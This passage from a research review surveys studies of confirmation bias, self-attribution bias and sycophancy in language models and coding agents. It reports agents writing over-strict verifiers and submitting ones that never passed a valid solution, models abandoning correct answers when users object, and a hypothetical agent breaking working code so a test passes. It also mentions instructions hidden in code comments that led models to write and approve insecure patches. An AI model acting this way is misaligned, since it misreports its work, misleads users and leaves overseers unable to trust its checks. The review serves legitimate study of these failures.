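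This weakens the ratio as a measure of bias. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the ratio because their hidden rules are generally broad. But 3 of the 16 rules in their test games are very narrow: all three numbers end in 1, all are prime, or all are cubes. A model that guesses "all odd" when the rule is "all end in 1" should try something like 3, 5, 7, which would disprove its guess but counts as a compatible test.

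The objection also suggests another explanation for the Dual-Goal result. In an earlier study with people, which Klayman and Ha describe, participants with the DAX and MED labels made even fewer negative tests than usual. They treated MED as a second rule and tried cases they expected to fit it. The models may have done the same, since a test that fits a model's MED rule normally counts as incompatible with its DAX rule. If so, the prompt gave them a second guess to confirm, which happened to produce the useful tests, rather than making them more willing to refute a guess.

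An agent checking its code should choose inputs on which the code is most likely to be wrong. Whether it expects a yes or a no is secondary. Even a random test from among the years the faulty function calls leap years finds the mistake only 3% of the time, but any century year that isn't divisible by 400 finds it every time.

### A checker that banned the right file

Coding agents face Wason's version of the problem when the program they write is itself a check. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents write verifiers for 222 tasks. Each verifier was a program that should accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The agents could test their verifiers on solutions of their own. The researchers then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases.

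For all 19 models, the verifiers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. A verifier that is too strict corresponds to a guess that is too narrow, so testing it on solutions it was built to accept will not expose the mistake.

In one case, the task was to fix a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, that made certain database queries refer to the wrong type of record. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`. The same condition covered two other file names that can affect how tests run, so the agent was probably trying to stop solutions from tampering with the tests. But Django also keeps ordinary program code in files named `__init__.py`, and the task didn't prohibit changing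 them.

The agent then tested its verifier with a correct fix of its own, which changed a different file, `query.py`. The test didn't run properly at first, so the agent repaired how the verifier started other programs and reset the environment between runs, and corrected the format of the fix. The verifier then accepted the correct fix and rejected both an incorrect one and an empty one.

On the hidden cases, the verifier rejected all ten invalid solutions but also all four valid ones. Every valid solution changed `fields/__init__.py`, and the verifier rejected them before running any of their code. The four are variants of a single fix, so their rejections amount to one mistake.

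The same model, working in a different harness, wrote a verifier without the ban. Its self-tests also used only correct fixes that changed `query.py`, and these passed too. This verifier accepted all four valid solutions and rejected all ten invalid ones. Since the good verifier and the bad one passed the same kind of test, passing was no evidence that the ban was justified. Testing more fixes to `query.py` would not have helped, and neither would testing more incorrect fixes, because a verifier should reject those anyway. The agent needed to test a valid solution that changed an `__init__.py` file.

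Yin and colleagues call tests like these confirmatory self-testing. The tests show that a verifier accepts one particular solution, but not whether the task justifies the verifier's other requirements. They also found this in another model, Qwen3.7 Plus, which wrote a verifier for a task with an optional setting that had a default value. The verifier treated a missing setting as empty, so it rejected a valid solution that relied on the default. All of the model's own valid examples had included the setting explicitly.

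Yin and colleagues traced 16 verifiers written by GPT-6 Astra that rejected valid solutions because of an unjustified condition. Eight of them fit this description. In the other eight cases, the agent never got a valid solution to pass and submitted the verifier anyway. The researchers picked these cases to explain known failures, so the sample does not show how common either fault is.

They also don't show that the agent was protecting its verifier. An agent that would have fixed the bug in `query.py` naturally thinks of that fix when it needs a valid example. The resulting test is as uninformative as one chosen to pass, but the remedy may be simpler. The agent may only need a list of its own conditions and an instruction to try a valid solution against each.

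### What 157 wrong patches can show

Mao, Lei and colleagues (*EGSS*, 2026) ran an agent based on Kimi-K2-Instruct, an open model from 2025, on 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. In 440 runs, the agent wrote tests, ran them and revised its patch, the set of changes meant to fix the issue. The final patch was still wrong in 157 of those runs (35.7%). The researchers call this self-deceptive debugging and say that checking from a single point of view is prone to confirmation bias.

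The percentage alone gives little support for that name, because it nearly matches the model's overall failure rate. Kimi-K2-Instruct resolved 63.2% of the 500 issues in single attempts, so it failed on 184. If these are the same runs, the 60 without a self-check included 27 failures, or 45%. Runs with a self-check would then have failed somewhat less often, but 60 runs are too few to be sure. The agent also chose when to check, so checking may not explain the difference.

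Difficult tasks could account for most of the wrong patches. When the model attempted each issue four times, it produced at least one correct patch for 71.8% of the issues. It failed all four attempts on the other 141, so roughly three-quarters of the failures in single attempts probably came from issues that were too hard for it.

Difficulty explains why the patch was wrong, but not why the agent submitted it after testing. A good test would have failed on a wrong patch, however hard the issue was. The agent may have lacked the knowledge to write such a test, its test may have checked for the wrong result, or it may have tried only cases that its patch handled. The 157 runs could include all three, as well as runs in which the agent saw a failure but had no better fix.

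As a remedy, Mao and colleagues pooled the tests from several runs, used them to filter the candidate patches, and had several models vote on the rest. With four ordinary attempts per issue, this raised Kimi-K2-Instruct's success from 65.4% under an earlier selection method to 66.6%. A perfect choice among the same patches would have given 71.8%. If the only problem had been that each run picked cases that suited its own patch, tests from the other runs should have exposed many more of the wrong patches. The small gain suggests that the runs also missed some of the same cases, or that many of the tests were poor for other reasons.

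A direct test of bias would compare the test inputs a model chooses when it is shown a wrong program with those it chooses when it is not. The experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues come close to this, and they suggest that the main problem was wrong expected results rather than conveniently chosen inputs. The evidence that models favour cases that fit their own guess is therefore much stronger for number games than for ordinary code.

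## Why a model's own earlier answer carries extra weight

When an agent checks its code, its prompt usually still contains that code and whatever the agent has written about it, so the agent sees its own answer while judging the result of the check. People tend to grow more confident in an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. This bias is hard to measure in people because they can't forget a recent choice on request, but an experimenter can delete a language model's answer from the prompt.

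### Deciding again with the first answer hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Most of their results come from the small open model Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities. Each question had two options, and the model chose correctly about three-quarters of the time. The experiment ran as follows:

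1. The model picks an option. The researchers record the probability it gives to each one, after a correction that brings these probabilities closer to how often the model is right.
2. A second message either leaves the first answer visible or replaces it with "xx".
3. The same message gives advice from another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agrees with the first answer, opposes it, or is also replaced with "xx". The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could set its answer as they liked.
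4. The model gives its final answer.

These are the shares of answers that changed between the two decisions:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing | close to 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12% is calculated from the published figures, not reported directly. It is the natural baseline because a model that sees neither its first answer nor any advice is just answering the same question twice. Some answers change because the model picks its words partly at random and reacts to small differences in the prompt, but none changed when the first answer was visible.

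The model was also more confident in its first choice when it could see it. Without advice, its final confidence in that choice was almost exactly right on average when the choice was hidden, but 0.21 too high when it was shown. That is like being 96% sure when 75% is justified. Seeing the choice gave the model no new information, since the choice came from the same knowledge the model was using for its second decision.

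### Simpler explanations for the effect

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying the visible answer without rereading the question. They asked which of two numbers was even, which the model always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but changed its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it did reread the question. Still, it kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases, perhaps partly because some of the advice supported it.

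Another possible explanation is that the model gives text in the prompt more weight than knowledge from training, whoever wrote the text. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities with their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained the facts as well as the first answer. The model still changed fewer answers when the first one was shown (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

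The effect did disappear when the message attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The model then changed 31.3% of the answers when they were hidden and 33.2% when they were shown. This suggests that an answer carries extra weight only if it appears to be the model's own. But the new message also included a remark that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and that remark alone could make a model less inclined to keep the answer.

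The larger Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their initial answers less often when they could see them. A 2026 journal version by Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and co-authors in *Nature Machine Intelligence* keeps the main conclusions. But all of these models are now old, and the size of the effect may well differ in current ones. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) found that the effect depended heavily on the prompt and might be weaker in larger models.

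### Opposing advice moved the models too far

An agent that clings to its answers should give too little weight to objections. Gemma 3 12B gave them too much. If the model has confidence p in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability a prefers the other option, Bayes' rule gives

new confidence = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a)

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, the model's confidence should fall from 0.8 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so it should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. At that rate, its confidence in this example would fall to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. Agreeing advice moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

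By the same formula, switching makes sense only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. The model switched much more readily:

| Adviser's accuracy | Bayes' rule favours switching below | The model switched half the time at |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The model changed many answers it had good reason to keep in response to an adviser who was right half the time on two-option questions, which is no better than guessing.

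When the model could see its first answer, its unearned confidence in that answer partly cancelled its overreaction to opposing advice. After such advice, its confidence in the answer was 0.30 too low with the answer hidden and 0.09 too high with it shown. With the answer shown, the two errors cancelled almost exactly for Gemma 3 27B, while GPT-4o's confidence was still 0.25 too low. Hiding an earlier answer removes the unearned confidence, but it can leave the model more easily swayed by a bad objection.

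Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have made the models too deferential. An adviser's opinion is also a different kind of evidence from a failed test, so we can't apply the 2.58 figure to coding agents.

### The same answer in the user's message

A chat model reads text divided into turns, some marked as the user's and some as the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same answer in either a user turn or an assistant turn and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested six open models on general-knowledge questions with four options, using three ways of asking about confidence. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. For GPT-5.2, a newer and much stronger model,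 the difference was 8 to 22 points.

The researchers did this with all four options of each question. Only one option could be right, so confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on how they asked, the average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the assistant's turn. The models were too ready to accept incompatible answers in either position, but more so in the assistant's turn. They had not chosen most of these answers, so the position was enough to raise confidence. A small part of the difference may come from the wording, since one version of the question changed from "the answer" to "your answer".

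Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues think the model infers from its earlier answer that it must have been confident, or it would have given a different one. In some theories of human confidence, people similarly treat a choice as a sign of how good the evidence for it was, because they can't always recall that evidence.

That inference can be sensible when an agent reached an answer through a long calculation that is no longer in its prompt, because the answer preserves information the agent would otherwise have to work out again. But Gemma 3 12B had picked its latitudes without any written calculation, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had filled in the answers themselves, so nothing about how those answers were produced justified the extra confidence.

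### When a model rates its own patch

The closest evidence for coding agents comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). Self-attribution bias means rating the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as one's own. The models received real software issues with the relevant files, wrote a patch in one step and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale. The projects' own tests then determined whether each patch was right.

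The researchers had the model rate the patch in three settings: in the same reply in which it wrote the patch, in a new reply with the patch in its previous turn, and in a fresh conversation with the patch in a user's message.

To compare the ratings, they used a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning: pick one passing and one failing patch at random, and AUROC is the probability that the passing patch has the higher rating, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random ratings give 0.5. Suppose three passing patches have ratings of 9, 8 and 7, and two failing ones have 5 and 3. All six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If the failing patches get 7 and 4 instead, five pairs are in order and one is tied:

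AUROC = (5 + 0.5) / 6 ≈ 0.92

In the experiment, AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same reply as the patch. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order was therefore about 1%, 8%, and 11%, respectively.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding a point to every rating would have left it unchanged. It fell because the ratings of failing patches were inflated more. Good patches may have had less room to rise because their ratings were already high. Whatever the reason, the inflation is greatest for the patches that users of the ratings most need to catch. An AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for a model judging code it has not run, so the drop is probably a better guide to other tasks than the 0.99 itself.

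Models also made worse approval decisions. In another experiment, the researchers used instructions hidden in code comments to get models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own.

### Why stating who wrote it changes little

Telling a model that it had written a patch changed its ratings much less than placing the patch in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a fresh conversation and either told the model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. For any given model, the average ratings typically differed by less than half a point across these three conditions.

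Actual authorship also mattered. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation presented them as Claude's own work. Across the coding experiments, ratings were most inflated when models rated patches they had written themselves. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the models recognise their own output, but did not find out how. A single letter in a multiple-choice test has no recognisable style, so its position in the conversation was enough to raise confidence. With code, position and recognition may both contribute, and a statement about who wrote the code provides neither cue.

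This seems to conflict with the latitude experiment, in which a sentence denying that the model wrote the answer removed the effect entirely. The conversation otherwise presented that answer as the model's own, so a label may be able to cancel an impression of authorship but not create one. This is only a guess, because the tasks and models were so different.

A newer study suggests that a changed rating need not lead to a worse decision. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found that the stated author of an answer affected its rating. However, all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer in a matched test, whichever author it was labelled with. This is reassuring for mistakes that models can readily recognise, but because every answer was corrected, the test cannot show whether a label would affect the correction of harder mistakes.

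Who wrote the code also seems to matter less when a model writes tests than when it gives a rating. In the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, faulty code did about the same harm whoever seemed to have written it. Khullar and colleagues did not study long agent sessions, and their models had no test results to consider when rating a patch. It is still unknown whether a model would keep an inflated rating after seeing a clear test failure.

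### Reflections that repeat the answer

Models that reason in writing before they reply often continue after reaching an answer, with phrases such as "let me double-check". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models and used another model to mark every point where a possible answer appeared. A reflection is the text between one such answer and the next. Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, and for most models and problem sets fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

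These figures sound worse than they are, because repeating a right answer does no harm beyond the extra text. Even a model that judged its own work perfectly would mostly repeat itself. If it got 85 of 100 problems right at the first attempt and rechecked each answer four times, it would correct the 15 wrong answers at the first recheck and change nothing else. Only 15 of its 400 reflections would change the answer, so 96% would repeat it. For a model that never changed anything, the figure would be 100%, so the percentage can hardly distinguish the two.

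A better measure is the share of wrong first answers that get repaired. Kang and colleagues also built a detector that stops the model's reasoning as soon as an answer appears. With it, Qwen3-8B got 80.9% of the problems right on average, compared with 84.7% when it could finish. Reflection therefore repaired about a fifth of the wrong first answers, net of the right answers it spoiled. On Math500, the easiest set, accuracy rose from 94.4% to 97.4%, so more than half of the wrong answers were repaired. On AIME 2025 it rose from 65.0% to 70.8%, a repair of about a sixth. These shares may be a little too high because the detector sometimes stops in the wrong place. They still suggest that many of the remaining errors came from problems the model couldn't solve, however long it reflected.

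To suppress some of the repetition, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) prevented models from writing "wait" when the models gave the word a low probability (*Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*). The solutions became 8% to 19% shorter, with almost the same accuracy.

One of the paper's excerpts shows when such a reflection does matter. The problem is to count the ways to arrange three mathematics books and five English books on a shelf if each subject must stay together. The model calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds that this is correct. But the 6 counts every position for the block of mathematics books, including four that split the English books. Only the two ends of the shelf are allowed, so the answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. The confirming phrase would be the same after a correct calculation, so a reader can't use it to judge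 whether the calculation is right.

Models also seem to have difficulty learning to correct themselves from examples. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on sets of solutions, varying the share that contained a successful correction from 0% to 100%. Even at the highest share, the models were no better at turning a wrong answer into a right one, which they did in about 4% to 6% of attempts. In another experiment, training on solutions with more reflections raised accuracy by about four points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

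### Does longer reasoning reduce the bias?

The strongest evidence that a model's own earlier answer carries extra weight comes from *DERELAB*, a benchmark by Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026). It tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when given an exception. To take an invented example, suppose a model is told that dorvs normally glow and that Milo is a dorv. It should conclude that Milo glows. If it is then told that Milo is an exception, it should withdraw that conclusion and answer that Milo doesn't glow. The real tasks also use made-up words, so that models can't rely on prior knowledge of the world.

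The researchers look at the questions on which the model's previous answer was yes, and calculate

bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after contrary evidence

For Qwen3-32B, the gap on tasks like this one was 0.67 with thinking mode off and 0.01 with it on. In a second type of task, where members of a group inherit the group's properties, the gap fell from 0.30 to 0.07.

The only other reasoning model in the study, GPT-5-mini, does not fit this pattern. Its gap on the first type of task was also 0.67. It correctly labelled 95.4% of the contrary updates as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right answer to the main question after only 20.3% of them. On the inheritance tasks, its gap was zero. So it could give up a conclusion, and something about the first type of task must have caused the gap there.

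Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the harmfulness of its own code, and found no consistent change in the bias. In the latitude experiment, OpenAI's o1-preview had a larger gap between its hidden and shown answers than Gemma 3 12B did, even though o1-preview was an early reasoning model.

| Study | What the model had to do | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
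| Sadhu and colleagues | Revise a conclusion after a new fact | Qwen3-32B, thinking off or on | Bias gap fell from 0.67 to 0.01 |
| Khullar and colleagues | Rate its own code without any new facts | Claude Sonnet 4, several budgets | No consistent change |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Decide again with its answer hidden or shown | o1-preview, no version without reasoning | 42.6% changed when hidden, 18.1% when shown |

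These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. The bias gap shows whether a model handles contrary facts worse than supporting ones. A model that answered yes to everything would have a gap of 1, even if its earlier answers had no influence on it. Sadhu and colleagues did not hide those answers or attribute them to anyone else, so their benchmark can't show how much extra weight a model gives an answer because it is its own. Thinking may have helped Qwen3-32B simply because applying rules and exceptions takes several steps.

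The rating experiment kept the code the same and changed only where it appeared in the conversation. Longer reasoning gave the model no new facts, and it began after the patch had already been presented as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues still found that longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases, and they suggest that the added text may have made the patch look less like the model's own work.

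This suggests that when a test fails, longer reasoning is more likely to help an agent work out what the result implies than to make it judge its own code impartially. No experiment here tested that directly.

Reasoning can also strengthen the view a model started with. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for this with a property of rational belief. Someone who is 70% sure of something may become more or less sure after thinking about it, but can't expect in advance to become more sure, since that expectation would already justify a higher figure. Written as a formula, with p₀ for the belief before reasoning and p₁ for the belief after it:

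average of p₁, given p₀ = p₀

If estimates that start at 70% end at 80% on average, and those that start at 30% end at 20%, the reasoning is entrenching the initial view. The study found this pattern in GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models, in tasks that included forecasting and judging arguments, and even with prompts that asked for critical thinking. On questions with known answers, stronger entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. This suggests that the models weren't just correcting first estimates that were too cautious, which would produce the same pattern but should improve accuracy.

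## Giving way to users while resisting evidence

An agent that keeps its code after a failed test may abandon the same code when a user writes, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." This seems backwards, since the test supplies a specific input and result while the user gives no reason. Sycophancy is shifting an answer toward what a user appears to want or believe without a good reason. Agreeing with a user isn't sycophantic in itself, because users are often right.

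### Sycophancy and human approval

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published one of the first systematic studies, using questions on which people disagree, such as those about politics or philosophy. According to Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, large models in that study agreed with a user's stated opinion even before developers had turned them into assistants. Training on human feedback neither strengthened nor removed this tendency.

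A year later, in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested models on sums, which have a definite answer. Nearly all the models rejected plainly wrong sums almost every time, but they tended to accept those sums if the user had agreed with them.

The usual explanation for why assistants give way to users is how developers train them. People compare pairs of replies and mark the better one, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model rates highly. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that whether a reply matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. The reward model they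 studied also favoured truthful replies, so the two preferences can compete.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such training makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β the strength of the training, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model initially agrees with a false claim with probability p, and the average multiplier for agreeing replies is w times the one for correcting replies. Then

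new probability = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

With w = 1.5, training raises a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 27%, but only from 1% to 1.5%. Training amplifies an existing tendency and has little effect where the model is nearly certain.

Human preference for agreement may also be weaker than this account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has participants from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For false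 moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Training a model to agree with true claims can still do harm. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that a model trained on examples in which it confirms users' correct answers to arithmetic problems learns to confirm wrong answers too.

### A claim in the question and an objection afterwards

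Yao and colleagues measured 13 open models from five families, at several stages of training. For each multiple-choice question, they calculated the model's lead, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of a wrong one. The push is the part of this lead that a user's suggestion removes:

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. With a push of 2, a model that gives its own answer a 90% probability and the suggested one 5% keeps its answer, because its lead is ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.9. At 60% and 30%, the lead is about 0.7 and the model switches. A model that changes fewer answers may therefore be more certain without being any more critical of users, and greater certainty makes it more likely to keep wrong answers as well as right ones.

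Even models trained only to predict text gave more weight to a suggestion included with the question when it came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly widened such differences. When a user objected after the answer without giving a reason, the models trained only to predict text largely kept their answers, but the finished assistants gave up more than half of the right answers they held least firmly and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

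This change appeared as soon as the models had learned to imitate example conversations, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in one model family and increased it in another. Human approval therefore can't fully explain the change, at least in these small models of seven to eight billion parameters.

### Does it matter who objects?

A sycophantic model might give a user's opinion more weight than a tool's output. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, added a claim that a plausible wrong answer was correct, and varied the source of the claim. Users had more influence than neutral third parties, but much less than apparently credible sources such as experts and textbooks.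 A lookup tool was particularly influential, and a user who merely reported the tool's result influenced most models nearly as much.

The models also followed the user's wrong answer about as often when told that only a private grader would see the reply. This is evidence against deliberate flattery, but it doesn't rule out a habit learned from human ratings, which could persist no matter who reads the reply.

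Models that deferred more to users also tended to accept good evidence more often. In a test where half of the suggestions were corrections, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from users and 27% of those from credible sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates, so a developer who makes a model stand up to users may also make it less likely to accept a correct result.

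If tool results influence models so strongly, it is odd that agents dismiss failed tests, which are also tool results. The difference may lie in what the result contains. The lookup tool supplied an answer that the model could adopt. A failed test shows only that the code's output differs from the expected result, so the agent can blame either one. A user who objects has already said that the answer is wrong. If this conjecture is right, agents should revise their code more often when a tool reports "the code is wrong" than when it reports the same failure as two unequal values.

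### Does confidence protect an answer?

Agents might also resist tests because they are sure of their code, and give way to users on questions where they are less sure. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* (NeurIPS 2025) provides a standard for judging this behavior. A model is belief-consistent if, on average, it defers no more often when its confidence is high than when it is low. The definition doesn't specify how often a model should defer overall.

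Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, measured this property in seven models. They recorded a model's answer and its confidence, then challenged the answer, for instance by calling it incorrect. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers the model kept. This correlation is +1 if the share rises with every step in confidence and −1 if it falls with every step.

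Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. The score depends partly on how one measures confidence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when confidence meant agreement among repeated answers, but 0.04 when it meant the probability the model gave to its answer being true. Because the score reflects only the order of the groups, a model that kept 86% of its least confident answers and 95% of its most confident ones, with steady increases in between, would score a perfect +1 even though confidence made little difference.

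The shares of answers that the models kept are more revealing:

| Questions | GPT-4o: accuracy | Kept if right | Kept if wrong | Gemini 2.5 Pro: accuracy | Kept if right | Kept if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a short program | 84% | 95% | 87% | 88% | 100% | 56% |
| Short factual questions | 35% | 57% | 30% | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| Graduate-level science | 49% | 55% | 33% | 73% | 40% | 43% |
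| School mathematics | 90% | 99% | 91% | 98% | 79% | 0% |

GPT-4o kept 87% of its wrong answers about programs but gave up 43% of its right answers to factual questions. A user challenged the answers in both cases, so the source of the challenge can't explain the difference. GPT-4o's confidence might explain it, if its much higher accuracy on programs is a fair guide to how confident it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this explanation less well, because it was more accurate in school mathematics than on programs but still gave up more of its right answers in mathematics.

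High confidence did even less to stop the models studied by Yao and colleagues from changing their answers when the user named an alternative. When the user replied "I think the answer is B" to a correct answer, the finished assistants switched in 61% to 100% of cases. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of answers. In most model families, the reply changed confident answers nearly as often as doubtful ones. Qwen2.5 was an exception, changing only about a quarter of its most confident answers.

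Asking models to state their confidence made deference more consistent in most of the models Pal and colleagues tested, but Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, found that it made models give way to persuasion sooner.

### The pull of an answer already in the conversation

A model may also shift toward any answer that appears in its prompt, regardless of who proposed it. Yao and colleagues tested the sentence "One of the listed options is B," which names an option without endorsing it. Its effect was between half as large and just as large as that of a professor's statement that B was right. Much of what looks like deference in small models may therefore be a response to the mere mention of an answer.

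The same pull could bias an agent toward its own code after a failed test, because the code and the agent's comments on it usually take up far more of the prompt than the test output. But a general pull can't be the full explanation, because in the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, a visible earlier answer lost its extra weight when the message attributed it to another model.

Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, found that Claude Opus 5 is selective about which statements it follows. The model had to give the colour code of an invented item or abstain. It adopted a false code from an earlier assistant message in none of 22 usable trials, but from a tool result in 14 of 24. When the experiment was repeated, it did so in 0 of 24 and 7 of 24 trials, respectively. When the user announced the tool result or plain text record in advance, the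 model adopted the false code from the tool in 57 of 60 trials and from the text in all 60. Whether a statement is presented as a relevant record seems to matter more than whether it comes from a tool.

In a separate run, Claude Opus 5 could check the code with an independent tool. It did so in all 144 conversations and always gave the correct answer. The model had no answer of its own to defend, though, so this doesn't show that it would accept a test result showing its own code was wrong.

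An objection can also lead a model to drop its answer without adopting the user's. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models had to diagnose patients who insisted on a wrong diagnosis. When the patient's idea was close to the right one, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations but adopted the patient's idea in only 15.7%. The remaining changes were to a third diagnosis. A tendency to agree with the patient can't explain those, though some may be ordinary variation between replies.

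### Updating a belief, preserving it and ignoring noise

To tell whether a model is too stubborn or too easily swayed, we need to know what it should believe at each step. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark BeliefTrack for this purpose in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*. The model gets a list of possible answers, then new evidence each turn. After each turn it has to name all the answers that still fit, and a program calculates the correct set.

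The BeliefTrack benchmark has two tasks. In Rule Discovery, which is based on Wason's experiment, the possible answers are rules about three numbers. In Circuit Diagnosis, they are faults in an electrical circuit, and the evidence is instrument readings. In an invented example of Rule Discovery, the three possible rules are that the numbers increase, that their sum is above 10, and that the largest and smallest differ by at most 5.

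| Turn | New information | Rules that still fit | What the turn tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 fits | All three | |
| 2 | 3, 8, 1 does not fit | Increasing; differ by at most 5 | |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7 fits | The same two | Preserving a belief |
| 4 | Correction: 3, 8, 1 does fit | Sum above 10 | Updating it |
| 5 | A professor insists on "increasing" | Sum above 10 | Ignoring noise |

The correction on turn 4 is demanding because the model has to restore a rule it had already excluded.

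These are the failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, before and after training on Rule Discovery:

| Failure | Rules, before | Rules, after | Circuits, before | Circuits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not preserve the correct set | 47.0% | 6.0% | 43.2% | 20.0% |
| Did not update to the new set | 60.0% | 8.0% | 62.7% | 21.4% |
| Did not ignore noise | 83.7% | 18.6% | 95.4% | 34.9% |

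The training rewarded overlap between the model's set and the correct one, and it helped even with circuits and noise, which were not in the training examples. Written instructions to track the evidence were less reliable, and in Rule Discovery they raised the share of failed updates from 60% to 69%.

The untrained model thus had trouble both keeping a belief and changing it. But the first two rows count any wrong set, even if the model never had the right one, so they include plain errors of logic. The rates are also high because a case counts as a failure if the model fails in any of three runs. If the runs were independent, a 19% failure rate per run would produce the 47%.

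Larger models did better, but Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 still had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7% in a pilot test with 135 noisy Rule Discovery cases. In the main experiments, appeals to authority hurt performance the most, usually followed by remarks that reinforced the model's own prediction. Time pressure and emotional appeals hurt it less.

### When the user supplies the expected answer

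A user's mistaken belief can also end up in the agent's own tests. Suppose someone requests a leap-year function and mentions that 1900 was a leap year. If the agent uses this as the expected result, a correct function fails the test, and removing the century rule makes it pass. The agent has then broken working code to match the user's belief, and the passing test makes the change look correct.

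Following the user can be right here. The function may need to match an old spreadsheet that counts 1900 as a leap year, and users are entitled to decide what their program should do. The agent should find out whether the user is specifying a behaviour or is mistaken about the calendar.

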